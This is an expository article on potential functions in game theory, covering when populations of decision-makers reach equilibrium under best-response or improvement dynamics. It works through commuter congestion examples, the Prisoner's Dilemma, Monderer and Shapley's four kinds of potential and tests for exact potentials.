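# Potential functions and the convergence of decision-making populations

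## Populations of decision-makers and what it means for them to settle

In game theory, a potential function assigns a number to every combination of choices a group of decision-makers could make, and that number rises whenever one of them gains by changing their own choice. If there are finitely many combinations, the number cannot rise forever, so people who make such changes one at a time must eventually reach a combination where no one can gain by changing alone. Robert Rosenthal's *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1973) gave a function of this kind for congestion games, in which people share roads or other resources and how well each person does depends on how many others use the same ones. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in *Potential Games* (1996).

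The decision-makers, or agents, need not be people. In *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022) mention people choosing smartphone apps and complying with health policies, organisms cooperating, and exchanges inside a tumour. In each case the agents keep adjusting to one another, and it is not obvious that they ever stop.

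### The drive to work as a game

A game consists of a set of agents, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each agent under every combination of choices. Road traffic is a standard example. Drivers do not choose a route in isolation, because congestion affects how good each route is (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012, *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*). A commuter has to consider both which route is shortest and where other people are driving (Sadler, *Environmental Networks*, MIT lecture slides).

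Four commuters drive into the same town every morning. The river road is short but narrow, and the trip takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, so a lone driver takes 10 minutes and all four together would take 40 minutes each. The ring road takes 25 minutes and a lane through the villages takes 28, however many cars use them. Each driver wants a short trip, so a driver's payoff is the negative of their travel time.

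A state is the list of what every agent currently chooses, for instance "river, river, river, ring". With four drivers and three roads there are 81 states. (In a very large population it is more convenient to let the state record only the share of agents making each choice.)

In the state just given, each river driver spends 30 minutes driving. A better reply is any switch that raises an agent's payoff while everyone else's choice stays the same, so the lane and the ring road are both better replies for a river driver. A best response is a choice that gives the highest payoff available, and here only the ring road does.

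If one river driver moves to the ring road, the two who remain on the river road take 20 minutes and have no reason to leave. The two on the ring road take 25 minutes, and either would take 30 by switching to the river road. Nobody can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium, and this one is pure because nobody chooses at random. Any two of the four drivers can be the ones on the river road, so the game has six pure equilibria.

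It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which agents randomise. Suppose every driver tosses a fair coin each morning, heads for the river road and tails for the ring road. A driver who takes the river road then shares it with 1.5 other cars on average, so the expected trip is 10 × 2.5 = 25 minutes, the same as on the ring road. When the other three toss coins, a driver therefore can't do better than to toss one too. Some games have only mixed equilibria. If Ann wants to drive on the same road as Bob while Bob wants to avoid Ann, one of them would gain by switching whichever roads they choose, so they are in equilibrium only when both randomise.

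### Who revises, and by what rule

An equilibrium is a property of a state, and its definition doesn't specify whether the population ever reaches one. Studying that requires a description of how agents change their choices. Sakhaei and colleagues use a revision rule and an activation order. The revision rule determines each agent's next choice from the current state. If agent *i* is activated at time *t*, its next choice is *x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *f*ᵢ(*x*(*t*)), where *x*(*t*) is the state and *f*ᵢ is the agent's rule. The activation order determines which agents are activated and when.

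Best response is the most common rule in this literature. Tim Roughgarden's textbook *Twenty Lectures on Algorithmic Game Theory* presents it as a simple procedure in which agents search for a pure equilibrium by switching one at a time. The rule is short-sighted because an agent considers only the payoff available now, not how others will react. Imitation demands even less of an agent. For example, a commuter can copy whoever had the quickest drive yesterday without knowing anything about roads that nobody took.

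The activation order can matter as much as the rule. If all four drivers start on the river road, at 40 minutes each, and revise asynchronously (one at a time), the first two to get a turn move to the ring road and then everyone stays. If they instead revise synchronously (all at once), all four move to the ring road. The next morning each of them sees that the river road is empty and would take a lone driver 10 minutes, so all four go back. They repeat this for ever, although the payoffs and the rule are the same. Partly synchronous revision lies between these extremes, with some of the agents, perhaps a different group each day, revising together.

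### Satisfied does not mean well off

Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, ask whether agents in a network are likely to arrive at "decisions with which they are satisfied", which they equate with the network reaching an equilibrium state. Le, Rajaee and Ramazi (2022) ask the same question about populations that include imitators. In this work, calling a state "satisfactory" means only that no agent would switch decisions under its revision rule. If agents best-respond, and keep their current decision when they have nothing to gain by switching, the satisfactory states are exactly the pure Nash equilibria.

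None of this makes the outcome good. The table follows the four commuters through the states in which nobody uses the lane.

| Drivers on the river road | Minutes for each of them | Who wants to switch under best response | Minutes for all four drivers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none there | all four | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | the three on the ring road | 85 |
| 2 | 20 | nobody | 90 |
| 3 | 30 | the three on the river road | 115 |
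| 4 | 40 | all four | 160 |

The drivers settle with two cars on the river road and a combined driving time of 90 minutes. With one car there, the total would be 85 minutes, but that state does not last, because each ring-road driver can save 5 minutes by switching and ignores the 10 minutes this adds to the trip of the driver already there. The settled state is also unequal, since two people drive for 20 minutes and two for 25. The slower pair count as satisfied only because neither can shorten their trip by switching alone. Sadler therefore asks separately what traffic looks like in equilibrium and how it compares with the best possible routing.

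The gap can be much wider under imitation. If all four commuters use the river road, no one has a quicker driver to copy, so all four are satisfied at 40 minutes each while a 25-minute road is empty. Le and colleagues give a more serious example, in which parents who decide by imitation whether to vaccinate their children may be in touch with an influential homeopath. Those parents can be satisfied, in the technical sense, with a decision that harms the child.

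### Almost surely

Many theorems about settling assume that turns are assigned at random, and their conclusions hold "almost surely", meaning with probability one. Sakhaei and colleagues explain the phrase with a coin. Someone who keeps tossing it will almost surely get tails at some point. An endless run of heads is possible, but the probability of getting only heads approaches zero as the number of tosses grows.

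Suppose that each commuter tosses a coin every morning and reconsiders the route only if it comes up heads, so that the drivers revise partly synchronously. With all four on the river road, they settle the next day if exactly two of the four coins show heads, which happens in 6 cases out of 16. With three on the river road, exactly one of those three must toss heads, which happens in 3 cases out of 8. The states with one car or none on the river road give the same two fractions. So the chance of settling the next morning is 3/8 from every unsettled state in the table, and the chance that the drivers are still moving after *n* mornings is (5/8)ⁿ, which is less than 1 per cent after ten mornings. All four drivers could toss heads every day and keep switching roads together for ever, but this has probability zero.

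The argument works because the chance of settling does not shrink toward zero. Sakhaei and colleagues ensure this for one-at-a-time revision by assuming that turns are drawn independently and that every agent's chance of getting the next turn stays above some fixed positive number. Any finite sequence of turns then almost surely appears eventually. With three agents and equal chances, a particular run of eight turns has a probability of 1 in 6,561 on any one attempt, but in an endless process it will almost surely come up. To prove that a population settles almost surely, we therefore need only find, for every starting state, one finite sequence of turns that leads to rest.

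Stronger theorems cover every order of turns, including one that an adversary picks to keep the population from settling. They still require that every agent keep getting turns, because a driver who never gets one can stay in the slowest lane indefinitely.

### Populations that do not stop

If a population has finitely many states and everyone revises at once by a fixed, deterministic rule, it must eventually return to an earlier state. From then on it repeats itself, so it either stays at a fixed point or cycles. In *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* (2012), each agent responds to how many of its neighbours have taken an action, according to its own threshold. On any network and from any starting state, their play ends in a fixed point or a cycle.

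A population can settle in other ways when chance is involved or agents choose from a continuous range. In *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (2025), each agent picks a level of self-confidence between 0 and 1, with 1 defined as stubborn. The agents play best responses one at a time. With probability one, all of them leave the stubborn level within finite time, and the state converges to a set of Nash equilibria. This is weaker than convergence to one equilibrium, because a state can approach the set while still drifting along it.

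A population can also keep changing without ever settling, even with only three agents. In an example from Sakhaei and colleagues, each agent chooses between red and blue by adopting the colour that is least common in the whole group, itself included. If all three agents are red, blue is the rarer colour and all three want to switch. If two are red and one is blue, blue is still rarer, so the two red agents want to switch. Once one of them gets a turn and switches, two agents are blue and one is red, and both blue agents want to become red. The same holds with the colours exchanged. At least two agents want to switch in every one of the eight possible states, so the population has no satisfactory state and cannot settle under any order of turns.

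Sakhaei and colleagues trace a run that starts from a uniform state, with agents taking turns in the order 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1. The population passes through seven of its eight states, and after the seventh turn it is back where it was after the first. If the turns follow a suitable repeating pattern, the population cycles. If the agents take turns at random, it moves irregularly among the six states that contain both colours and never returns to a uniform one.

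Although the population keeps moving irregularly, its long-run averages settle. Suppose each agent has a one-in-three chance of taking the next turn. From any two-coloured state, the population stays put with probability 1/3 (when the agent with the rarer colour gets the turn) and moves to each of two neighbouring states with probability 1/3. In the long run it spends a sixth of its time in each of the six states, and every agent is blue half the time. A fixed set of long-run probabilities like this is called a stationary distribution. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) shows that when agents have limited information and play best responses one at a time, they converge to a pure equilibrium suited to that setting if there is one, and otherwise only to a stationary distribution.

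The three agents look like nonconformists, people who avoid whatever too many others are doing. This is puzzling because Ramazi and colleagues proved that networks made up entirely of nonconformists almost surely settle, as do networks made up entirely of conformists. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) cites it as known that both kinds of network converge when agents revise their choices one at a time.

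The words "yourself included" resolve the puzzle. The nonconformists of Ramazi and colleagues react to their neighbours, whereas an agent in the colour example also counts itself and overlooks that its own switch will change the count. In a group of two reds and one blue, a red agent moves to blue because blue is rarer, which makes blue the majority colour. If it had looked only at the other two agents, it would have seen one of each colour and had no reason to move.

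The commuters would also keep switching roads if they made the same mistake. With two cars on the river road, a ring-road driver who forgets to count his own car expects a 20-minute trip there, against 25 minutes on the ring road. He switches, and the trip takes 30 minutes. A driver then leaves the river road, the time drops back to 20 minutes, and the next ring-road driver to get a turn is tempted to switch for the same reason.

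## Why a potential function forces improvement to stop

The four commuters do settle if they take turns and count their own cars, and tracking a single number shows why. Each road contributes the sum of its trip times with one car, two cars, and so on up to the number of cars actually there, and the number is the negative of the total across all roads. With all four drivers on the river road, it is −(10 + 20 + 30 + 40) = −100. If one of them moves to the ring road, 25 replaces 40 in the sum, so the number rises to −85. The rise of 15 is exactly the number of minutes the driver saves. A second driver saves 5 minutes by making the same move, which raises the number to −80, and from there every possible switch would lower it.

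Rosenthal found this function for congestion games. It works because all the cars on a road take equally long, so the last term in a road's sum is the trip time of whichever driver leaves. The function differs from the drivers' total time, which is lowest with one car on the river road rather than two.

### Four kinds of potential

Agent *i* chooses *x*ᵢ, everyone else chooses *x*₋ᵢ, and *u*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff. If agent *i* switches from *x*ᵢ to *y*ᵢ while the others keep their choices, its payoff changes by Δ*u*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ). The same switch changes a function *P* of the state by Δ*P* = *P*(*y*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) − *P*(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ). Monderer and Shapley distinguish four kinds of potential by how closely these two changes must agree. For each kind, the required agreement must hold for every agent, every available switch and every combination of choices by the others.

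| Kind of potential | Condition on every single-agent switch |
|---|---|
| Exact | Δ*u*ᵢ = Δ*P* |
| Weighted | Δ*u*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ Δ*P*, where *w*ᵢ is a fixed positive number for each agent |
| Ordinal | Δ*u*ᵢ > 0 if and only if Δ*P* > 0 |
| Generalised ordinal | If Δ*u*ᵢ > 0, then Δ*P* > 0 |

The table lists the conditions from strongest to weakest. An exact potential is a weighted potential with all weights equal to 1. A weighted potential is ordinal because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. An ordinal potential meets the generalised condition by definition.

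Monderer and Shapley illustrate an exact potential function with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects, A and B, each decide whether to confess. The table gives A's payoff, then B's, then the potential.

| | B confesses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A confesses | 1, 1 (*P* = 4) | 9, 0 (*P* = 3) |
| A stays silent | 0, 9 (*P* = 3) | 6, 6 (*P* = 0) |

If B stays silent, A gains 3 by confessing (from 6 to 9), and the potential rises by 3, from 0 to 3. If B confesses, A gains 1 by confessing too (from 0 to 1), and the potential rises by 1, from 3 to 4. The game is symmetric, so B's switches give the same figures, and switching back reverses the signs. The potential is highest where both confess, the only equilibrium. Both suspects would be better off if both stayed silent, but the potential is lowest there because it reflects only what each agent gains by switching alone.

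Roth's (2017) lecture notes, *When do Best Response Dynamics Converge?*, contain an example of a weighted potential. Each agent places a job on one of several identical machines and wants a machine with a small total load. Suppose there are two machines and two jobs, of one hour and two hours. If the jobs share a machine, its load is 3. By moving to the empty machine, the owner of the short job can reduce the load it faces to 1, a gain of 2, while the owner of the long job can reduce it only to 2, a gain of 1. Half the sum of the squared loads is 4.5 when the jobs share a machine and 2.5 when they don't, so it falls by 2 whichever agent moves. In general, it falls by the mover's gain times the size of the mover's job. Its negative is therefore a weighted potential, and each agent's weight is 1 divided by the size of its job.

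Some games have an ordinal potential but no exact one. *Potential Games*, a set of lecture slides (Yildiz, 2024), gives an example by altering one payoff in another Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents get 5 each if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both defect, the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 2 instead of the usual 1. Defecting is always the better reply, so the number of defectors is an ordinal potential. An exact potential would have to rise by the same total from joint cooperation to joint defection, whichever agent defected first. But if the first agent defects first, the gains are 1 and then 2, for a total of 3. If the second agent defects first, the gains are 1 and 1, for a total of 2. Weighting the agents' gains doesn't help, because the second agent gains twice as much in one order as in the other, while the first agent gains 1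 in both.

Authors use these names differently. Roth calls a function "ordinal" even if it meets only the generalised ordinal condition, so a theorem about "ordinal potentials" may assume less than Monderer and Shapley's definition requires.

### The proof, and how many switches it allows

Suppose a game has finitely many agents and choices, and a potential of any of the four kinds. The agents start in some state *x*⁰ and switch one at a time, always to a better reply, passing through states *x*¹, *x*², *x*³ and so on. Game theorists call this sequence an improvement path.

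1. Every switch raises the switcher's payoff, so it also raises the potential: *P*(*x*⁰) < *P*(*x*¹) < *P*(*x*²) < …
2. The potential has only one value in each state. If the agents came back to an earlier state, the potential would have to be higher than itself, so they never do.
3. There are finitely many states, so the agents run out of new ones and the path ends.
4. If any agent still had a better reply in the last state, that agent could switch and make the path longer. So nobody has one, and the last state is a pure Nash equilibrium.

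The game therefore has the finite improvement property, meaning that every sequence of single-agent switches ends if each switch raises the switcher's payoff. The proof requires only the weakest of the four conditions, and it holds regardless of which better reply an agent picks or who goes next. Agents who take the first improvement they notice eventually stop switching, just like agents who search for the best one.

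The same reasoning shows that a pure equilibrium exists. In a state where *P* is highest, a better reply would raise *P* further, which is impossible, so no player has one. If Ann wants to share a road with Bob and Bob wants to avoid her, their game has no pure equilibrium, so it can't have a potential of any kind.

An improvement path never visits a state twice, so, as Yildiz notes, it contains at most |*S*| states, where |*S*| is the number of states in the game. It therefore has at most |*S*| − 1 switches, which is 80 for the four commuters and their three roads.

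The other limit uses the size of the gains. If the potential is exact and every better reply gains at least δ, every switch raises *P* by at least δ. The total rise cannot exceed the distance between the highest and lowest values of *P*, so

number of switches ≤ (*P*ₘₐₓ − *P*ₘᵢₙ) / δ.

For the commuters, *P* ranges from −112, with everyone on the village lane, to −80. The smallest possible gain from a switch is 2 minutes, which a driver gets by moving from a river road with three cars on it to the lane. Since *P* can rise by at most 32, the drivers switch at most 32/2 = 16 times. The longest improvement path is shorter than this, because nobody joins the river road once two cars are on it, and nobody leaves it unless there are more than two. That path has six switches, in which all four drivers move from the lane to the ring road and then two of them move on to the river road.

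In larger groups the two limits are much further apart. Twenty commuters with the same three roads have about 3.5 billion states, but their potential runs only from −2,100 to −480, so they can make at most 810 switches. *Regression Equilibrium* (2019) uses the same method for a game between *N* agents on a sample of *m* data points. The range of the game's potential grows only with the logarithm of *N*, and each improving switch gains at least 1/(*mN*), so the number of switches is at most of order *mN* log *N*. An ordinal potential gives no such limit in terms of payoffs, because it must rise with each improving switch but not by any particular amount.

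### From stopping back to a potential

The converse also holds. Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has the finite improvement property if and only if it has a generalised ordinal potential, and *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (2026) still relies on this equivalence. Proving the converse requires constructing a potential for a finite game, given only that its improvement paths end.

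Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, constructs a potential by counting states in a game where every improvement path ends. For each state *x*, let *P*(*x*) be the number of states from which some improvement path leads to *x*. Suppose an agent in state *x* has a better reply that leads to state *y*. Adding this switch to any improvement path that leads to *x* gives a path to *y*, so every state counted for *x* is also counted for *y*. State *x* is itself counted for *y* but not for *x*, because a path from *x* back to *x* would be a cycle that agents could follow for ever. So *P*(*y*) is at least *P*(*x*) + 1, and *P* is a generalised ordinal potential.

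In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, no improvement path leads to joint silence, so its count is 0. Each state with one confession has a count of 1, because only joint silence leads there. Joint confession has a count of 3, because all three other states lead there. The counts put the states in the same order as Monderer and Shapley's exact potential, which was 0, 3, 3 and 4, but the differences between counts no longer equal the players' gains.

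In *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, Milchtaich constructs a potential with a more useful meaning. Its value in a state is minus the length of the longest improvement path that starts there. Each better reply shortens the longest remaining path by at least one step, so this potential also rises. Its absolute value is the largest number of switches the agents can still make, which is zero at the equilibria. For the four commuters on the village lane, the potential is −6.

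Both constructions require tracing the improvement paths first, so they are little help in finding a potential for a large game. But the equivalence implies that a game without a generalised ordinal potential must contain a cycle of better replies. Milchtaich's 1996 paper gives an example with two drivers and three roads. The first driver likes an empty road 1 best, then road 2, then road 3, and likes sharing road 1 least. The second driver likes an empty road 2 best, then road 1, then road 3, and likes sharing road 2 least.

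The first driver starts on road 3 and the second on road 2. The first driver moves to road 2, and the second moves from there to road 3. The first then moves to the empty road 1, the second follows, and the first leaves for road 3. The second then returns to the empty road 2, and both are back where they began. All six switches are better replies, so the game has no potential of any kind.

The game still has two pure equilibria, and drivers who always best-respond reach one of them. In the starting state, the first driver's best response is to move to the empty road 1, and then each driver has their favourite road. The finite improvement property requires every sequence of better replies to end, including sequences where drivers choose a better road but not the best one. This is a stronger condition than convergence requires when agents always best-respond. Milchtaich's later paper states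 that best responses never cycle if and only if some function rises whenever a player improves their payoff by switching to a best response.

### Ties, and the game G1

Ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials differ only when a switch leaves the switcher's payoff unchanged. An ordinal potential must then stay level, because it rises if and only if the switcher gains. If it fell, switching back would raise it without a gain. A generalised ordinal potential can rise, fall or stay level at such a switch. *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) gives an example in which two agents get zero whatever they do, so every function is a generalised ordinal potential. Every state is an equilibrium, but a switch from some of them may still raise the function. With an exact, weighted or ordinal potential, a state is a pure equilibrium if and only if no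 single switch raises *P*.

Monderer and Shapley used a two-by-two game, G1, to show that the finite improvement property does not guarantee an ordinal potential. The row agent's payoff comes first.

| | Column plays *a* | Column plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays *a* | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Row plays *b* | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the agents start at (*a*, *a*), with Row's choice listed first. Row gains by moving to *b*, Column then gains by moving to *b*, and Row gains by moving back to *a*. They stop at (*a*, *b*), because switching would lower Row's payoff from 2 to 0 and leave Column's at 0. These three moves are the only better replies in the game, so every improvement path is part of this one, and the game has the finite improvement property. Milchtaich's count gives the four states the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the order of the path.

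An ordinal potential would have to rise at each of the three steps along the path, so *P*(*a*, *a*) < *P*(*b*, *a*) < *P*(*b*, *b*) < *P*(*a*, *b*). But Column is indifferent between (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, *a*), so the potential would also have to be equal in those two states, which is impossible. If no agent is ever indifferent between two of its own choices, however, a generalised ordinal potential is always ordinal.

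The distinction also appears in games not designed as counterexamples. In *The Buck-Passing Game* (2018), agents on a network pass along a "buck" that none of them wants to hold. The paper finds a generalised ordinal potential for the version without randomised choices, and shows that this function is an ordinal potential if every agent has some chance of starting with the buck.

### What breaks without each premise

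The proof requires that there are finitely many choices, that only one member switches at a time, and that each switch strictly improves that member's payoff. For the population to settle at an equilibrium, every member must also keep getting chances to switch, and the payoffs must stay fixed.

When several agents switch together, the potential no longer has to rise. If the four commuters all alternate together between the river road and the ring road, the potential is −100 in both states, although any one of them leaving the river road alone would raise it by 15. Such cycles are the normal outcome in two-agent games with many choices and a randomly drawn potential. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) proved that simultaneous best responses in these games fall into a two-state cycle within 16 steps with a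 probability of at least 99 per cent.

G1 shows why the improvement must be strict. If Column also switches when it has nothing to gain or lose, it may move from (*a*, *b*) back to (*a*, *a*), and then both agents can cycle through all four states forever. An ordinal potential, however, does not change when an indifferent agent switches, so agents who never accept a loss can make only finitely many switches that benefit them. After that, they may still switch between equally good choices, like a lone driver who alternates between two identical roads.

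The proof limits how often agents switch, but a commuter who never gets a turn will stay on the village lane. Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, call an order of turns fair if every agent gets infinitely many. In a game with a potential function, a fair order is enough to bring the agents to an equilibrium if they switch one at a time and each takes a better reply whenever it has a turn and a better reply exists. If several agents may switch at once, Jaggard and colleagues proved that some fair order can keep them switching forever in any game with unique best responses and at least two pure equilibria, even if the game has a potential function.

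Fairness doesn't limit how long an agent may wait for a turn. Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues, in *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, therefore use a stronger condition called liveness, which gives every agent at least one chance to move in every *T* steps. At least one switch then occurs in every *T* steps until the agents reach an equilibrium. If each of the four commuters gets at least one turn in every four, their six possible switches take at most 24 turns.

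Changing payoffs can keep a population moving even if it would settle under each set of payoffs separately. Two small games from Yildiz's slides show how. In one, two agents both get 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. In the other, they both get 1 if they choose differently and 0 otherwise. The agents always have equal payoffs, so in each game the common payoff is an exact potential, and they settle after at most one switch. But if the payoffs keep alternating between the two games, with time for an agent to switch before each change, every change unsettles the agents again. Something similar can happen to people choosing between electric and petrol cars. In the model of *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences*, people's preferences can shift as the options' costs and quality change. If the payoffs eventually stop changing,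 the proof applies from the last change onwards.

### Infinitely many choices

With infinitely many choices, agents may never run out of new states. Voorneveld gives examples with one agent, whose own payoff serves as an exact potential. If the agent can pick any whole number and its payoff is that number, it can always gain by picking a larger one.

A ceiling on the payoff isn't enough to rule out endless improvement. Suppose the agent picks a positive number *x* and gets −1/*x*. The payoff never reaches zero, but an agent who moves from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and so on gains every time. The gains (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit under the ceiling.

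The remedy is to ignore small gains. *The Buck-Passing Game* defines an ε-improvement path as one in which every switch gains at least ε, a positive number fixed in advance. If the potential is exact and never exceeds some number *M*, agents who start at *x*⁰ can make at most (*M* − *P*(*x*⁰))/ε such switches. When they stop, no agent can gain ε or more by switching alone, so the state is an ε-equilibrium, which usually means that no agent can gain more than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent who starts at *x* = 1 makes fewer than 100 switches, and any *x* above 100 is an ε-equilibrium.

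Improvement may never stop if the potential has no upper bound. In an example that Voorneveld takes from Norde and Tijs, two agents each name a natural number, *i* and *j*, and receive payoffs of *i* − *j* and *j* − *i*. One agent wins what the other loses, but *i* + *j* is still an exact potential, because raising either number by 1 adds 1 to both that agent's payoff and the sum. Either agent can always gain as much as it likes by naming a larger number, so the game has no approximate equilibrium for any ε.

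Voorneveld proved that if a game has a generalised ordinal potential and only one agent has infinitely many choices, then for every ε > 0 and every payoff level *k* there is a state in which each agent either can gain at most ε by changing its choice or already receives at least *k*. An agent whose payoff is the whole number it picks can meet the second condition, because it can always pick a number that is at least *k*.

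Improvement can continue forever even when agents choose from a bounded range. In Voorneveld's last example, two agents pick numbers *x* and *y* between 0 and 1. The first agent's payoff is *xy*⁶/(*x*² + *y*²)³ and the second's is *x*⁶*y*/(*x*² + *y*²)³, with both zero if *x* = *y* = 0. Both payoffs are continuous. From (1, 1), where each agent gets 0.125, the first can roughly double its payoff to 0.256 by moving to ½. That leaves the second with about 0.008, which it can raise to 0.0625 by also moving to ½. Both agents now have half their original payoff, and they can repeat these moves from ½ to ¼, then to ⅛, without end. Each move raises the payoff of the agent who makes it, but both payoffs shrink towards zero over successive rounds. Meanwhile, the ordinal potential *xy*/(*x*² + *y*²)³ grows sixteenfold in each round and has no maximum.

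## How to tell whether a game has a potential

Monderer and Shapley found a test for exact potentials that doesn't require tracing improvement paths. It examines four states at a time.

### The cycle test

A closed path is a sequence of single-agent switches that ends in the state where it began. The switches may help or hurt the agents who make them. If the game has an exact potential, each switch changes the switching agent's payoff by the same amount as it changes the potential. The potential ends at the value it started from, so the switching agents' payoff changes must sum to zero.

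Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse, that a game has an exact potential if the sum is zero around every closed path. They showed that it is enough to check closed paths of four steps, in which one agent switches, another agent switches, and then each switches back in the same order.

The table shows the test for two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, both suspects start silent. In matching pennies, Row and Column each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match and loses 1 to Column if they differ. Both players start with heads.

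| Prisoner's Dilemma | Change for the switcher | Matching pennies | Change for the switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confesses | +3 | Column turns to tails | +2 |
| B confesses | +1 | Row turns to tails | +2 |
| A returns to silence | −1 | Column returns to heads | +2 |
| B returns to silence | −3 | Row returns to heads | +2 |
| Sum | 0 | Sum | 8 |

Going around the cycle in the other direction gives matching pennies a sum of −8, which is still nonzero, so the game has no exact potential. It has no potential of any other kind either, because all four switches in the table are better replies and the agents could repeat them forever. A game with a nonzero sum can still have an ordinal potential, as Yildiz's altered Prisoner's Dilemma does with a sum of 1.

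Checking four-step closed paths is enough because the switches in any longer closed path can be reordered. Suppose two agents switch one after the other. Switching in the opposite order leads to the same state, so the two orders together form a four-step closed path. When that path sums to zero, changing the order leaves the total unchanged. We can therefore keep swapping neighbouring switches until all of Ann's come first, then all of Bob's, and so on. Ann's switches take her back to her original choice while nobody else moves, so her gains and losses cancel. The same is true for everyone else, so the whole path sums to zero.

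The test also gives a way to build the potential. One state can be given any value, and the value of every other state is found by moving to it one player's switch at a time, adding the switcher's payoff change at each step. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) uses the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go out together but Row prefers opera and Column prefers football.

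| | Column: opera | Column: football |
|---|---|---|
| Row: opera | 3, 2 (*P* = 3) | 0, 0 (*P* = 1) |
| Row: football | 0, 0 (*P* = 0) | 2, 3 (*P* = 3) |

We can start with *P* = 0 at the bottom left. Row gains 3 by switching to opera, so *P* = 3 at the top left. Column loses 2 by switching from there to football, so *P* = 1 at the top right. Row then gains 2 by switching to football, so *P* = 3 at the bottom right. Column gains 3 by switching directly from the bottom left to the bottom right, which gives the same value. In a game that fails the cycle test, two such routes would give different values for some outcome. The starting value is arbitrary, so any two exact potentials for the same game differ by a constant.

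### Equal influence on each other's incentives

A rearrangement of the four-step sum makes its meaning clearer. Fix everyone's choices except those of agents *i* and *j*. Let *G*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ) be what *i* gains by switching from *x*ᵢ to *y*ᵢ when *j* plays *x*ⱼ, and define *G*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) in the same way. The four changes sum to zero exactly when

*G*ᵢ(*y*ⱼ) − *G*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ) = *G*ⱼ(*y*ᵢ) − *G*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ).

In words, *j*'s switch must change *i*'s incentive to switch by the same amount, and in the same direction, as *i*'s switch changes *j*'s. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each suspect's confession lowers the other's gain from confessing by 2 (from 3 to 1). In matching pennies, Column's move to tails raises Row's gain from moving to tails by 4 (from −2 to 2), while Row's move to tails lowers Column's by 4. These changes differ by 8, which is the sum in the table.

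Candogan and colleagues give an example with three drivers and two roads that has no exact potential for two reasons, either of which would be enough. First, one driver loses 2 for each other driver on the same road, but the other two don't care where that driver goes, so the influence runs only one way. Second, one of those two wants to avoid the other, who wants to share a road, and their influences on each other are equal in size and opposite in sign.

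The condition concerns incentives and not welfare. If a neighbour's music annoys Ann equally whether she stays in or goes out, it lowers her payoff but doesn't affect what she should do, and she needn't have any such effect on the neighbour. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, expresses this as a formula. A game has an exact potential *P* if and only if every agent's payoff can be written as

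*u*ᵢ(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + *W*ᵢ(*x*₋ᵢ),

where *W*ᵢ depends only on what the others do. Everyone shares the term *P*, and no agent can affect its own term *W*ᵢ.

For each suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, *W* is 6 if the other stays silent and −3 if the other confesses. A confession therefore lowers the other suspect's payoff by 9 through *W*, which that suspect cannot change. When both confess, this loss outweighs the rise of 4 in the shared term, which is why such a poor outcome can have the highest potential.

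### Smooth payoffs

Sometimes agents choose a quantity instead of picking from a list. If each chooses a number from an interval and payoffs are twice continuously differentiable, the four-step path can shrink to an arbitrarily small rectangle, and the condition becomes

∂²*u*ᵢ/∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ = ∂²*u*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ

for every pair of agents, everywhere. The left side measures how a small increase in *j*'s choice changes *i*'s marginal payoff, meaning what *i* gains from a small increase in its own choice. The right side measures the same influence in the other direction.

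Suppose two bakers make *x*₁ and *x*₂ loaves and the price of a loaf is 12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂. The first baker's revenue is *x*₁(12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) and the second's is *x*₂(12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂). Both cross-derivatives are −1, so the game passes. Its potential is

*P* = 12(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁² − *x*₂² − *x*₁*x*₂,

whose derivative with respect to *x*₁ is 12 − 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, the first baker's marginal revenue. The bakers' costs can be as different as we like, provided that each baker's cost depends only on their own output. Subtracting both costs from *P* gives the new potential.

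If an extra loaf from the second baker lowers the first baker's price by 2, while the first baker's loaves still lower the second's price by only 1, the cross-derivatives are −2 and −1. The game no longer has an exact potential, but it does have a weighted one. Ewerhart (2017), in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games*, states the general rule that a weighted potential requires one positive weight per agent that makes the cross-derivatives equal everywhere.

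Monderer and Shapley wrote that they knew of no such formula for ordinal potentials, but Ewerhart found conditions that a game with one must meet at its equilibria. Suppose two bakers are at an equilibrium where each one's choice lies inside its interval and its payoff curves downward in its own choice. If one would respond to a rival's extra loaf by baking more, while the rival would respond by baking less, the two can circle a small rectangle around the equilibrium forever, with the baker who moves gaining at every step. So the game can't have even a generalised ordinal potential unless the bakers' influences on each other have the same sign or one of them is zero.

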